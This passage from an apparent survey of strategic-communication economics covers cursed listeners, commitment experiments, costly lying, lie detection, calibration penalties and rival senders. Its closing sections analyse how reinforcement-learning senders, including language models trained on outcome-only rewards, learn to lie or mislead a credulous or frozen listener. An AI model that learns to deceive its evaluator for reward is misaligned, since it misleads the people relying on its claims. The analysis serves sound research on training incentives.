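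The analyst could do all of this without lying, by saying "between $30 and $38" instead of "$34". Credulous investors who think every value in the range is equally likely would settle on $34. Bayesian investors who know that the analyst's ranges always start at the true value would settle on $30. So V(true) and V(any) are equal, as they were for the committed prosecutor facing Bayesian judges.

### Partial sophistication

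People may also be sceptical to a degree. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, propose a model for this, named after the "winner's curse", the tendency of auction winners to overpay because they ignore what the other bidders' low bids imply. A cursed player correctly predicts how often other people will take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on what they know. A number κ between 0 and 1 measures the mistake. After hearing message m, a cursed receiver's belief is

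(1 − κ) μ(θ | m) + κ P(θ),

a blend of the Bayesian posterior and the prior. At κ = 0 the receiver is Bayesian, and at κ = 1 the message has no effect.

In Eyster and Rabin's example, a used car is equally likely to be a "lemon", worth nothing to anybody, or a "peach", worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The price is fixed at $1,000, so the seller will sell only a lemon. A Bayesian buyer realizes this and refuses to buy. A cursed buyer puts the chance of a peach at κ/2 and the car's value at 1,500κ dollars, so he buys if κ is above 2/3.

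The same mistake makes the judge in the courtroom example harder to persuade. The judge convicts if (1 − κ)μ + 0.3κ is at least 0.5, where μ is the Bayesian posterior. At κ = 0.4 that requires a μ of 0.63, and a committed prosecutor using the best rule wins 47 convictions in 100 instead of 60. Above κ = 5/7 the judge wouldn't convict even if the prosecutor had promised to tell the whole truth and the evidence rested on that promise. A prosecutor who can't commit and calls everyone guilty leaves the judge at 0.3, whatever κ is. Cursed listeners are therefore no easier to lie to than Bayesian ones, at least in this game. Cursedness resembles the naivety about silence, because the listener reads too little into the speaker's choices.

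Eyster and Rabin show this in a game modelled on politicians who feel bound not to lie to voters but free to leave things out. The sender's type t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where a higher t is more embarrassing, and the sender can reveal it or stay silent. If everyone above some cutoff r stays silent, their true average is (1 + r)/2. A cursed voter blends this with the overall average of 1/2 and guesses

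κ/2 + (1 − κ)(1 + r)/2.

A sender at the cutoff r must be indifferent between revealing r and staying silent and receiving the voters' guess, which gives r = 1/(1 + κ). With Bayesian voters (κ = 0), r is 1 and every sender reveals, as in Milgrom's unravelling argument. At κ = 0.5, the worst third of senders stay silent, and voters guess that their average is 0.67 when it is actually 0.83.

An experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, which Eyster and Rabin reanalyse, has nearly the same structure. Each of four sellers had an object worth between 1 and 125 cents, with every value equally likely, and could reveal or conceal the value but not misstate it. Four bidders then competed for the objects. Over 60 rounds, sellers concealed 85 of 240 values. The concealed objects were worth 31 cents on average, and the winning bids averaged 39. When Eyster and Rabin included only players with more than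 ten rounds of experience, sellers concealed 32 of 120 values, and the winning bids averaged 27 cents for objects worth 23. Experienced bidders evidently still overpaid, but by less.

Some of the overpayment may have another cause, because people overbid in this type of auction even when nobody has anything to hide. About half of the bidders behaved almost as though fully cursed, and the other half bid more than the model can explain. Hidden objects sold for 39 cents, so sellers should have hidden only objects worth less than that, which would have averaged about 20 cents. But they also hid more valuable ones, as though they expected bidders to be even more naive.

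Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested reactions to silence more directly, using a simple sender-receiver game and asking players what they believed. Senders disclosed good information and withheld bad. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they had repeated feedback. Outside the laboratory, listeners often don't get that feedback because they never find out what the speaker left out.

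### Promises and proof in the laboratory

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) reports an experiment that covers all three models of communication. The computer draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the guess is red. The setup is the same as in the courtroom example, except that the prior is 1/3 instead of 0.3.

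The sender first announces a rule for which message follows which colour. Then the sender sees the ball and can secretly revise the message. The message follows the announced rule with a known probability of 20, 80 or 100 per cent, and otherwise follows the revision. In half of the treatments the sender can say anything. In the other half the sender can only name the true colour or send a blank message. The 384 participants, all New York University undergraduates, kept one role for 25 rounds, changed partners every round and saw the full outcome each time. The analysis uses the last ten rounds.

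To measure how much senders revealed, Fréchette and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ball's colour and the guesses an ideal Bayesian receiver would have made. The correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they always reveal the colour.

| Probability that the announced rule applies | True messages only: predicted | True messages only: observed | Lies possible: predicted | Lies possible: observed |
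|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The results broadly fit the theory. Stronger commitment made messages more informative when senders could lie and less informative when they couldn't. At 80 per cent commitment, senders who could lie announced rules with an informativeness of 0.43, but their secretly revised messages had an informativeness of 0.02. When senders couldn't lie, informativeness rose from 0.83 to 0.99 after the revision, because a sender who had seen a red ball now wanted to prove it.

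The sizes fit the theory less well. A fully committed sender facing Bayesian receivers should gain nothing from being able to lie, so the two observed figures in the bottom row should match, but they were 0.77 and 0.34. Fréchette and colleagues trace most of the gap to senders who were "commitment blind", meaning that they behaved as if their announced rule didn't bind them. At 80 per cent commitment, about 30 per cent of the strategies of senders who could lie were commitment blind. These senders promised to say "red" whatever the colour, a message that tells the receiver nothing. Another 46 per cent of strategies were close to the theoretical optimum. In the truth-only version, 33 per cent of strategies were commitment blind, and these revealed nearly everything the sender knew. Simulations that allowed for these types and for random mistakes reproduced 70 to 80 per cent of the gap.

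A ban on false statements helped receivers more than the theory predicts, because it led senders who didn't understand commitment to tell the truth instead of lying indiscriminately.

The receivers were somewhat skeptical, though not perfect Bayesians. Most guessed red when the evidence exceeded a personal threshold. They also took account of how binding the rule was. When lying was possible and the rule was fully binding, they were 40 percentage points more likely to guess red if the rule made the message "red" more reliable than not. When the rule applied only 20 per cent of the time, the difference was 6 points.

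Many of these receivers wanted stronger evidence than the 50 per cent posterior that theory recommends, so it was a poor target. Fréchette and colleagues estimate that the most profitable rule would have had an informativeness of about 0.60 when lies were possible and 0.75 when they weren't, compared with 0.50 in theory. When listeners' thresholds vary, a speaker therefore does best by being somewhat more honest than theory recommends, while still pooling some bad cases with the good.

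Other experiments found more trusting receivers. Fréchette and colleagues cite several studies of cheap talk in which receivers believed more than they should have and senders revealed more than the theory predicts. Because the senders were more honest than predicted, trusting them was less of a mistake.

*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) studied how people communicate when they can prove only part of what they say. Each sender had two scores from 1 to 9 and wanted to be accepted. The receiver wanted to accept only if the scores added up to 11 or more, as they do in 36 of the 81 possible pairs. The sender made a claim about both scores, but the receiver saw only one of them. In the version where senders chose which score to show, they typically showed the higher one and exaggerated the lower one, which the receiver could not check.

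A receiver can do well against this without believing anything the sender says. In the best equilibrium for the receiver, the receiver accepts the sender exactly when at least one score is 7 or higher, which is right for 66 of the 81 pairs of scores. Always rejecting would be right for 45. Actual receivers did worse than this because they applied their rules erratically, and they did about equally badly when they could choose which score to check. Some senders with low scores admitted it, so receivers would have earned the most by taking the claims into account, but only in ways that a liar would have found hard to exploit.

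## What makes false claims expensive

In most of the cases so far, the speaker either could lie without penalty or could not lie at all. Many speakers can lie but risk a penalty. Suppose the prosecutor makes no promises but pays a fine for each false accusation, and each fine is as bad for the prosecutor as losing c convictions.

If the fine c for a false accusation is at least 1, the prosecutor gains nothing by lying. The judge can then believe every accusation, and the prosecutor earns 0.30 by telling the whole truth. If c is below 1, a judge who convicted on every accusation would tempt the prosecutor to accuse everybody, so in equilibrium a Bayesian judge convicts on only a share c of accusations. Accusing an innocent defendant then gains c on average and costs c, so the prosecutor is willing to accuse just 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. Half of the accused are then guilty, which gives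 the judge a posterior of 0.5 and makes the judge willing to decide at random. With c = 0.5, the 60 accusations bring 30 convictions, and the fines cancel the value of 15 of them. The payoff is therefore 0.15, or 0.3c in general.

This prosecutor would welcome a heavier fine because it makes accusations more believable, but a prosecutor with a credulous judge would not. With a credulous judge, accusing everybody earns 0.3 + 0.7(1 − c), so the gain from being able to lie shrinks steadily from 0.70 to nothing as the fine c rises from 0 to 1.

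### When bigger lies cost more

Kartik lists several reasons why lying might be costly. An auditor may catch a false tax return, a manager has to spend time cooking the books, and many people simply dislike lying. A penalty in a language model's training reward could work in the same way. In the model, the cost grows with the size of the lie. If the state is θ, the sender claims m and the receiver picks y, the sender's payoff in the main example is

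−(y − θ − b)² − k(m − θ)².

The first part describes Crawford and Sobel's sender, who has a constant bias b. The second is the penalty for lying, weighted by k.

Over most of the scale, each state leads to a different claim, so a Bayesian receiver can work backwards to the truth. The amount of exaggeration satisfies

m − θ = (b/k)(1 − e^(−km/b)).

The exaggeration starts at zero, because a sender in the lowest state has no lower sender to be distinguished from. It rises with the state towards b/k, the level at which the cost of exaggerating slightly more equals the benefit of passing for a slightly higher state. Near the top of the scale there is too little room left to exaggerate, as there was with the referees' grades, so all senders above some cutoff claim the maximum.

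With b = 0.1, as in the earlier example, the equilibrium looks like this:

| Weight on lying (k) | Exaggeration rises to | States that all claim 1 | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss, with lying costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cheap talk, two intervals) | – | – | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | above 0.62 | 0.0045 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.10 | above 0.86 | 0.0002 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.025 | above 0.96 | under 0.0001 | 0.012 |

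Even a light penalty makes communication far more precise, although nearly every message is still a lie. The sender benefits too. As k rises, the last column falls towards 0.010, which is what a sender who could not lie at all would lose.

The penalty can also change who should make the decision. If the receiver let the sender choose y, the sender would pick θ + b, and the receiver would lose b², or 0.01. That is less than the receiver loses by listening to cheap talk, but more than it loses by listening to a sender with k = 0.25. Kartik proves that listening is better than letting the sender choose whenever k is at least 1/4 and b is below 3/16.

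The chance that a receiver is credulous restrains the sender much as a penalty for lying does. A chance q of credulity corresponds to k = q/(1 − q), so k = 1 at even odds. But when the receiver may be credulous, the sender loses least by claiming θ + b, where possible, rather than the truth.

Kartik connects the model to verifiable disclosure by letting the sender make vague statements, which carry no penalty if they include the true state. If the sender always wants the receiver to think the state is as high as possible, and the receiver assumes the worst about anything vague, the sender gains nothing from vagueness. As k, the size of the penalty for lying, shrinks to zero, every sender claims the maximum and the receiver learns nothing, as in cheap talk. As k grows without limit, the claims approach the exact truth, as in unravelling.

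### Catching some of the lies

A fact-checker may expose a lie without punishing the liar. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, Min and Ederer (2025) study a sender who commits to a rule for what to say, as in Bayesian persuasion, and a receiver who detects each lie with a fixed probability d. Suppose the sender is a prosecutor who can say only "guilty" or "innocent", and a checker flags only false statements. A flag then proves that the opposite of the prosecutor's statement is true.

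Under the 3/7 rule, the prosecutor accuses 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones. If the checker catches half of the lies, only 15 false accusations get through, and two-thirds of unflagged accusations are true. The judge needs only half of them to be true, so the prosecutor can accuse 60 innocent defendants instead of 30. Then 30 false accusations get through, as before. If the checker catches a fraction d of the lies, the prosecutor makes 30/(1 − d) false accusations and still wins 60 convictions.

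| Chance of catching a lie (d) | Innocent defendants accused | False accusations flagged | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 67 | 53 | 47 |

Up to d = 4/7, the extra lies completely cancel the checker's benefit. The judge still makes 70 correct decisions in 100, so would have no reason to pay for a checker that weak.

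At 4/7 the prosecutor is already accusing everybody. Continuing to do so would earn 0.3 + 0.7(1 − d), or 0.44 at d = 0.8, but a committed prosecutor can do better by also lying about the guilty. At d = 0.8, the best rule calls about 17 of the 30 guilty defendants innocent. The checker flags 13 of those statements, which proves guilt and leads to convictions. The other three or so go unflagged, along with about three truthful statements that a defendant is innocent. Since half of the people in that small group are guilty, the judge convicts all of them. The payoff is

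(1.6 − 1.3d) / (2 − d),

which is 0.467 at d = 0.8 and falls to 0.30 when the checker catches every lie.

The simpler formula, 0.3 + 0.7(1 − d), does hold for a prosecutor who can't commit, provided d is at least 4/7. The prosecutor accuses everybody, and the checker removes enough of the innocent defendants for the judge to convict the rest. The payoff would be the same with a credulous judge who believed every unflagged accusation. This is a rare case in which a prosecutor who can't commit gains from being able to lie to a Bayesian judge. At d = 4/7 the payoff is 0.60, compared with 0.30 from true messages alone.

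When d is below 4/7, a prosecutor without commitment can't win a conviction on an unflagged statement. The prosecutor's best strategy is then to call guilty defendants innocent and hope that the checker objects, which wins 30d convictions in 100 cases. A better checker can therefore hurt the judge, who decides 85 cases in 100 correctly at d = 0.5 but only 72 at d = 0.6. The figure of 85 depends on a prosecutor willing to say the opposite of what the judge should believe, which seems unlikely in a real court. Min and Ederer find a similar drop in the receiver's payoff when the sender's promise binds some of the time.

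False alarms lower the committed prosecutor's payoff. If a weak checker also flags a small share r of true statements, the payoff falls to 0.6(1 − r), because some guilty defendants go free.

A committed prosecutor can avoid the checker by being vague. The statement "guilty or innocent" is never false, so using it for the 60 defendants earns 0.60 even if the checker catches every lie. Catching lies also stops helping the judge when there are three or more possible states, even if the prosecutor has to name exactly one. For example, if a death might have been an accident, the prosecutor could say "accident" about both the guilty and the innocent people in the group that the judge is meant to convict. The statement is false for everyone in that group, so flagging it doesn't help the judge tell them apart.

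### Getting the odds right

A penalty can apply to claims about probabilities as well as claims about facts. In the working paper *Costly Miscalibration in Communication* (Guo and Shmaya, 2018), a prosecutor says that some defendants each have a 50 per cent probability of being guilty. If only 30 per cent of them are guilty, the claim is miscalibrated, and the prosecutor incurs a penalty that depends on the gap. This kind of error can't be detected from a single verdict, so somebody has to compare many claims with what turned out to be true.

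Guo and Shmaya (2021) apply the idea to online platforms in *Costly miscalibration*. The property site Redfin defined a "hot home" as one with at least a 70 per cent chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. The researchers followed 2,150 hot homes in Cook County, Illinois, and only 53.1 per cent had an accepted offer in that time.

Suppose the prosecutor receives a penalty of λ times the gap between the stated and true probability of guilt, averaged over all cases. The prosecutor says "50 per cent likely to be guilty" about 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants and "innocent" about the other 40. Every claim is accurate, so the penalty is zero. Adding one more innocent defendant to the first group would bring a penalty equal to λ/2 convictions. If the judge convicts on the first message with probability λ/2, the prosecutor has no reason to add anyone. The payoff is therefore 0.3λ for λ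 up to 2, where it reaches the full commitment payoff of 0.60.

The earlier fine on false accusations could never raise the payoff above 0.30. A heavy penalty for false claims produces full disclosure in Kartik's model but selective truth in Guo and Shmaya's, because the models differ in what an honest sender may say. A sender who must name an exact state can avoid the penalty only by revealing everything. Guo and Shmaya's sender can avoid it by pooling good and bad cases and stating the odds correctly.

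When λ is low, the sender may make more extreme claims than a fully committed sender would. In one of Guo and Shmaya's examples, buyers lose from five products in eight and gain from the rest. A committed platform would recommend 75 per cent of the products, and buyers would always follow. A platform with a low λ recommends 62.5 per cent, and buyers follow only some of the time. Its recommendations make a stronger claim, so each undeserved one reduces their accuracy more. Guo and Shmaya suggest that this helps explain demanding labels such as Airbnb's "superhost", whose holders may cancel no more than 1 per cent of bookings.

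If the penalty is almost flat for very small errors, the sender may overstate slightly no matter how large λ is. Guo and Shmaya prove that in almost all games, a high enough λ still brings the sender's payoff as close as one likes to the commitment payoff.

Some true but skewed statements also fail a calibration test. In an example from the working paper, a referee writes that a candidate's rank is equally likely to be anything from 1 to s, where s is the candidate's actual rank. The range always contains the truth, so naming it is not a lie in Sobel's sense. But every candidate described as ranking anywhere from 1 to 5 actually ranks 5, so the stated odds are wrong.

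### Charging for untruth and for misleading

In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) penalize the sender separately for saying something untrue and for leaving the receiver with a mistaken belief. They call a message deceptive if it makes the receiver's estimate differ from the sender's. This definition is narrower than Sobel's, which compares the message with every other available message.

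Their model assumes that words describe the world imperfectly. A job applicant knows something about their own ability, s, but the accepted language of a CV consists of grades, degrees and job titles. These would report s + x, where x is an error that only the applicant knows. Someone with a lucky exam result has a positive x. If the applicant reports r and the employer's resulting estimate of ability is P(r), the applicant's payoff is

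P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E[θ | s])².

The applicant wants the employer's estimate to be high. The applicant loses c for departing from what the credentials literally show, and loses e if the employer's estimate differs from the applicant's own best estimate of the true ability θ.

The penalty for untruth ties the report to s + x, which includes the error x. If this is the only penalty, the applicant exaggerates by the same amount whatever the credentials show. The employer subtracts that amount but can't remove x. Raising c reduces the exaggeration without making the report more informative.

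The penalty for misleading encourages the applicant to correct for x by playing down lucky grades a little or talking up unlucky ones. These reports are less literal but more informative about ability, so the employer's estimate responds more strongly to each extra point, which makes exaggeration more tempting. Raising e therefore makes beliefs more accurate and increases exaggeration, while raising c reduces exaggeration and, when e is above zero, makes beliefs less accurate.

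A simple case shows the sizes. Suppose applicants know their ability exactly, x is zero on average, and ability and x each have a variance of 1. If the employer's estimate rises by β for each extra point in the report, then β solves

eβ² + (2c − e)β = c,

and the average exaggeration is β/c.

| Charge for untruth (c) | Charge for misleading (e) | Average exaggeration | Share of the error x left in the report | Variance of ability given the report | Applicant's average penalty |
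|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 93% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 72% | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 11% | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.10 | 11% | 0.01 | 4.18 |

The employer is equally well informed in the last two rows, but the applicant's total penalty is almost five times as large in the final one. When the penalty for a given lie is small, applicants exaggerate enormously, but employers see through it and nobody gains. An applicant facing such a large total penalty might prefer not to apply.

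For this reason, Bertomeu and Cheynel recommend penalizing misleading claims heavily while tolerating some literal untruth. As e grows very large in this example, the employer learns nearly everything and the applicant's penalty approaches 1/(2c) + c/2. The first term comes from exaggeration and the second from correcting the error in the credentials. Their sum is smallest at c = 1, so penalizing untruth too heavily is also wasteful, because it punishes helpful corrections.

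If c is exactly zero, nothing ties reports to the truth. The model's smooth equilibrium disappears, and reports can convey at most broad categories, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

The recommendation would help with selective truth, because it would penalise the used-car seller whose true reply misleads and spare the referee whose inflated grade fools nobody. But it is harder to enforce. A regulator can check a literal claim against the facts, but to measure how misleading the claim was, it must also know what the speaker believed and what the listener concluded. American law uses both approaches. Bertomeu and Cheynel note that the securities regulator can penalise a material misstatement without showing that any investor relied on it, while damages at trial typically depend on the loss it caused.

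Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider an extra penalty that depends on the product of the two errors, so that an untruth is penalized more when it also misleads. With the right weights, the employer can learn nearly everything while the applicant's expected penalty shrinks towards zero. For some reports the product can be negative, which would mean paying the applicant. Bertomeu and Cheynel treat the term as representing lighter penalties for untruths that mislead nobody, and they don't propose actual payments.

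### Rivals

A competing speaker can also make lying less rewarding. Suppose a defence lawyer knows as much as the prosecutor and gets 1 for an acquittal. Adding this lawyer doesn't help the judge if both lawyers can say anything without penalty. The prosecutor wants a conviction and the defence lawyer wants an acquittal whatever the facts, so their contest produces the same chance of conviction for guilty and innocent defendants. The judge does best to ignore them both and acquit.

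Lying costs change the contest because the two lawyers no longer always face the same costs. If the defendant is innocent, only the prosecutor incurs a cost by contradicting the truth. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) models opposed senders like these and defines a sender's "reach" as the report far enough from the truth that its cost would equal the gain from winning. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) compares two such senders with one.

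In the courtroom, suppose each lawyer pays a fine of c for a false statement and the judge tosses a coin whenever they disagree. A prosecutor who falsely accuses an innocent defendant raises the chance of conviction from 0 to 1/2, so the prosecutor gains nothing by lying if c is at least 1/2. The same is true of a defence lawyer with a guilty client. With a fine of 1/2, both can therefore tell the truth, and the judge decides every case correctly. If there were only a prosecutor, the fine would have to be 1. The smaller fine is enough because of how the judge handles disagreement. If the judge always sided with the prosecutor, the fine would again have to be 1.

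Rivals may also know about different things. In *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026), two sellers each know whether their own product is good. A buyer will buy at most one, gaining 1 if it is good and losing 1 if it is bad. Each seller commits to a rule for its claims. The buyer picks the product more likely to be good, if its chance is at least one half, and chooses seller A with probability p when the two are tied. Telling the truth is then an equilibrium if and only if

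p × P(both good) ≥ P(only A good), and
(1 − p) × P(both good) ≥ P(only B good).

The conditions reflect what a seller gives up by lying. If seller B truthfully says its product is good, the buyer is certain of it. Seller A can tie only if the buyer is equally certain of A's claim, so even occasional lies lose the tie. Lying wins A extra sales only when B admits its product is bad. Honesty is therefore the better strategy when both products are good often enough. If the products' qualities are independent and p is 1/2, each product must be good at least two-thirds of the time.

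One of Teja and colleagues' examples satisfies the conditions. Both products are good with probability 0.49, only A's or only B's with probability 0.15 each, and neither with probability 0.21. Against an honest rival, an honest seller makes a sale 39.5 per cent of the time, and no other rule does better. A seller who always claimed to have a good product would sell nothing. The conditions fail when all four combinations are equally likely. With p = 1/2, an honest seller then makes a sale 37.5 per cent of the time, but one who always claims to have a good product makes a sale 50 per cent of the time. This is because the buyer accepts even odds whenever the honest rival has nothing good to sell.

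The buyer can repair this by committing to a different purchasing policy. Teja and colleagues let the buyer choose A with probability

p × μ(both good) + μ(only A good),

where μ is the buyer's posterior, and treat B in the same way. At even odds, the buyer then buys only half of the time. The seller who always claims to be good is back to 37.5 per cent, the same as an honest one. Under this policy, truth is an equilibrium whatever the prior, and in that equilibrium the buyer never has to turn down a good product when one is available. But the buyer must know how each seller uses its words, and must be willing to walk away sometimes from a product that is probably good.

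A credulous buyer does neither. Suppose the buyer in the example where honesty worked believes both sellers and tosses a coin when both claim their product is good. If A always makes that claim and B stays honest, A sells 68 per cent of the time and B 32 per cent. B does better by always making the claim too, and then each sells half the time, however bad its product is.

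## Which game a training process plays

The prosecutors, analysts and sellers in these models already know their best strategy, but a machine learning system has to find one by trial and error. The strategy it finds depends on how the listener behaves during training.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out messages, gets a numerical reward for each and becomes likelier to repeat the ones that earned more. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, use one of the simplest versions. The sender keeps a table of estimates, Q(θ, m), of what message m earns in state θ. After each message it moves the relevant estimate towards the reward r it has just received:

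Q(θ, m) ← Q(θ, m) + α [r − Q(θ, m)].

The learning rate α is 0.1 in the main simulations. The sender picks each message with a probability proportional to e^(Q(θ, m)/τ). These probabilities make up the sender's policy, its rule for which message to send in which state. The temperature τ starts at 0.1 and gradually falls, so the sender experiments less and less.

Suppose a prosecutor who can say "guilty" or "innocent" learns this way, and both estimates for innocent defendants start at 0. If the prosecutor calls two innocent defendants guilty and wins both convictions, the estimate for "guilty" rises to 0.1 and then to 0.19. The chance that the prosecutor calls the next innocent defendant guilty rises from 50 to 87 per cent. The update depends on the verdict and not on whether the accusation was true, so this is an outcome-only reward, one that depends on the listener's response and not on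 how the speaker obtained it. Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning adjust a network's weights instead of a table, but the principle is the same.

### A judge who never changes

The simplest listener to train against is a frozen one, which stays the same throughout training. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that a frozen opponent is effectively part of the environment, so the learner faces an ordinary one-player problem. If the frozen judge takes claims literally, calling any defendant guilty wins a conviction. The best policy therefore calls all 100 defendants guilty and scores 1.0 in training. Bayesian judges who know the policy acquit everyone, so the policy scores 0 against them.

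A frozen judge can be credulous even if it was perfectly rational before it was frozen. Suppose a Bayesian judge gets used to a prosecutor who follows the 3/7 rule, and a developer then freezes that judge and trains a new prosecutor against it. The judge learned to convict on "guilty" because half of the old prosecutor's accusations were correct, and it keeps convicting when only 30 per cent of the new prosecutor's are.

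Whether the new prosecutor lies depends on the wording the judge learned from. If the old prosecutor used the truthful wording "guilty or innocent" for the 60 defendants the judge should convict, the new one can say it about all 100 and win every conviction without saying anything false.

### A judge who keeps up with the policy

Now suppose the judge always knows the prosecutor's current policy and responds to it optimally, but can't tell whether a particular message was routine or an experiment. Calvano and colleagues argue that a prosecutor learning in this position can only play cheap talk. The prosecutor finds out what a different message would earn by occasionally sending one. The judge doesn't notice the departure and interprets the message as usual, so the prosecutor measures the gain from deviating while the judge's interpretation stays fixed. The prosecutor also estimates the gain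 in each state separately and ignores how changing its message in one state affects what it earns in the others.

If the prosecutor starts out honest, experimental accusations of innocent people lead to convictions, so they become more common. Once the prosecutor accuses more than 30 of the 70 innocent defendants, the judge stops convicting. The prosecutor then earns 0 for either word, whoever the defendant is, so all the estimates drift to 0 and the prosecutor ends up choosing words at random. The judge hears "guilty" about 15 guilty defendants and 35 innocent ones, still puts the probability of guilt at 0.3, and acquits.

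The rewards don't connect this collapse with the false accusations that caused it. Each false accusation earned a conviction while the judge still trusted the word "guilty". Afterwards, the word no longer persuaded the judge, whether the defendant was guilty or innocent. A prosecutor who could make only true statements would keep the judge's trust in the word and learn to earn 0.30.

### A judge who responds to each whole policy

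A developer can avoid the collapse by scoring whole policies instead of single messages. For each candidate policy, a judge first learns how a prosecutor following that policy uses words, and the developer counts the convictions only after that. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes this as a nested loop, in which the speaker changes slowly and the listener trains to convergence after every change. Updating both at the same speed produces a different game, usually with a different solution.

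If the prosecutor accuses all the guilty defendants and a share x of the innocent ones, the policy scores 0.3 + 0.7x as long as x is at most 3/7, and 0 beyond that. The best score is 0.60, as in Bayesian persuasion. A prosecutor who accuses a 31st innocent defendant now loses all 60 convictions, whereas in training against a judge who only keeps up with the policy as it changes, the same accusation looked like a gain of one conviction.

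The best policy is hard to find by small steps because the score drops abruptly to 0 just past it. Beyond that point the score is 0 for every x, so a prosecutor who starts there, or oversteps, can't tell which way to move.

| Judge during training | Policy learned | Score in training | Score from Bayesian judges who know the policy | Gain in training from being able to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
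| Frozen and literal | always "guilty" | 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Keeps up with the current policy | random words | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Responds to each whole policy | 3/7 rule | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The reward is one point per conviction in every row. Only the judge's behaviour differs, and it determines whether being able to lie helps the prosecutor, hurts the prosecutor or makes no difference.

### Learning to exaggerate without a conflict

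In the courtroom, the prosecutor's talk ends up random because the prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. Learners whose interests are closer to the listener's do better. Calvano and colleagues study Crawford and Sobel's game with a sender who learns from a table like the one above and a receiver who always responds optimally to the sender's current policy. In their simulations, the state is equally likely to be any of 21 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1, and the sender never quite stops experimenting.

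When the two sides want the same thing, the sender reliably learns to communicate, even if it starts by babbling. If the sender happens to use one message slightly more often in one state, the receiver's response to that message moves towards that state. Sending the message in that state then brings a higher reward, so the sender does it more often. In all 1,000 simulated runs, the final policy achieved at least 98 per cent of the possible gain from communication.

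No run ended with a fully honest sender, including the runs that started with one. Because the sender might be experimenting, any message could have come from any state, so the receiver picks an action somewhat closer to 1/2 than the message suggests. The sender wants the action to match the state exactly, so it learns to compensate by sending more extreme messages. Eventually it sends the same message for several states near each end of the scale. The sender and receiver have no conflict of interest, so this exaggeration comes entirely from the way the sender learns. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the experimentation very slowly, the sender nearly always became fully honest.

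### Cycles of inflation

A large enough conflict of interest keeps the sender's policy from settling. Calvano and colleagues prove that if the policy does settle, it must be close to an equilibrium. They also prove that with 21 states and a sender bias b above 0.025, it can't settle close to any equilibrium.

In the equilibrium with two intervals at b = 0.1, the receiver picks 0.15 for states below 0.3 and 0.65 for states above it. The sender needs only two messages for this and uses the spare ones only when experimenting. A spare message is therefore equally likely to come from any state, so the receiver responds to it with 0.5. A sender who sees 0.4 wants 0.5 but would otherwise get 0.65, so it learns to use a spare message, and the equilibrium breaks down. If the sender instead leaves no message spare by using several interchangeably for the same interval, any small imbalance between them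 grows, as it does when babbling breaks down.

In simulations with b at 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used the same messages for all the highest states and nearly revealed the exact state when it was lower. The lower messages kept changing their meaning, in a pattern Calvano and colleagues compare to an escalator. In each state the sender learned to send the message for a higher one, as referees do when they add a point to every grade. Over time the message that once meant the lowest state fell out of use, its meaning drifted back towards the average, and the sender began using it in middling states.

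The inflation doesn't mislead the receiver in this model, because the receiver always knows what each message currently means. Both sides earned more than in the best equilibrium that Crawford and Sobel's theory allows. This doesn't contradict the theory, because a sender in the middle of a cycle could usually gain by exaggerating a little more but hasn't learned to do so yet. By the time it has, the receiver has adjusted. The sender earned less when Calvano and colleagues gave it longer to experiment, the opposite of what they found when interests coincided. The extra communication therefore seems to depend on the sender being an imperfect optimiser.

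Calvano and colleagues suggest that a platform such as Airbnb, which recommends prices to its hosts, could therefore gain by letting a learning algorithm choose its recommendations, even if it could work out the best equilibrium itself. This would depend on hosts adapting quickly. The theoretical results still hold if the receiver must also learn, provided it learns much faster than the sender. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if the receiver lags behind, the sender would respond to outdated habits and overshoot, so its messages would become more and more extreme and might end up meaning nothing. The frozen judge is the limiting case of such a lag.

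They also tried adding a few naive receivers who took every message at face value, or a small penalty for departing from the ordinary meaning. The pattern of learning stayed much the same, but the sender came to use words in roughly their natural sense. Naive receivers can thus help determine whether a learned code looks like English.

### When both sides learn by trial and error

Condorelli and Furlan give the receiver its own table, so it too learns only from rewards. Their version has six states, six messages and eleven possible actions. They ran 1,000 simulations of up to ten million rounds at each of 101 levels of bias.

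Their learners did settle down, usually in an exact equilibrium. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium in this coarser game. Perfect communication is an equilibrium for biases up to about 0.1, but the learners reached it only when the bias was close to zero. When the learners experimented more, they ended up closer to the best equilibrium.

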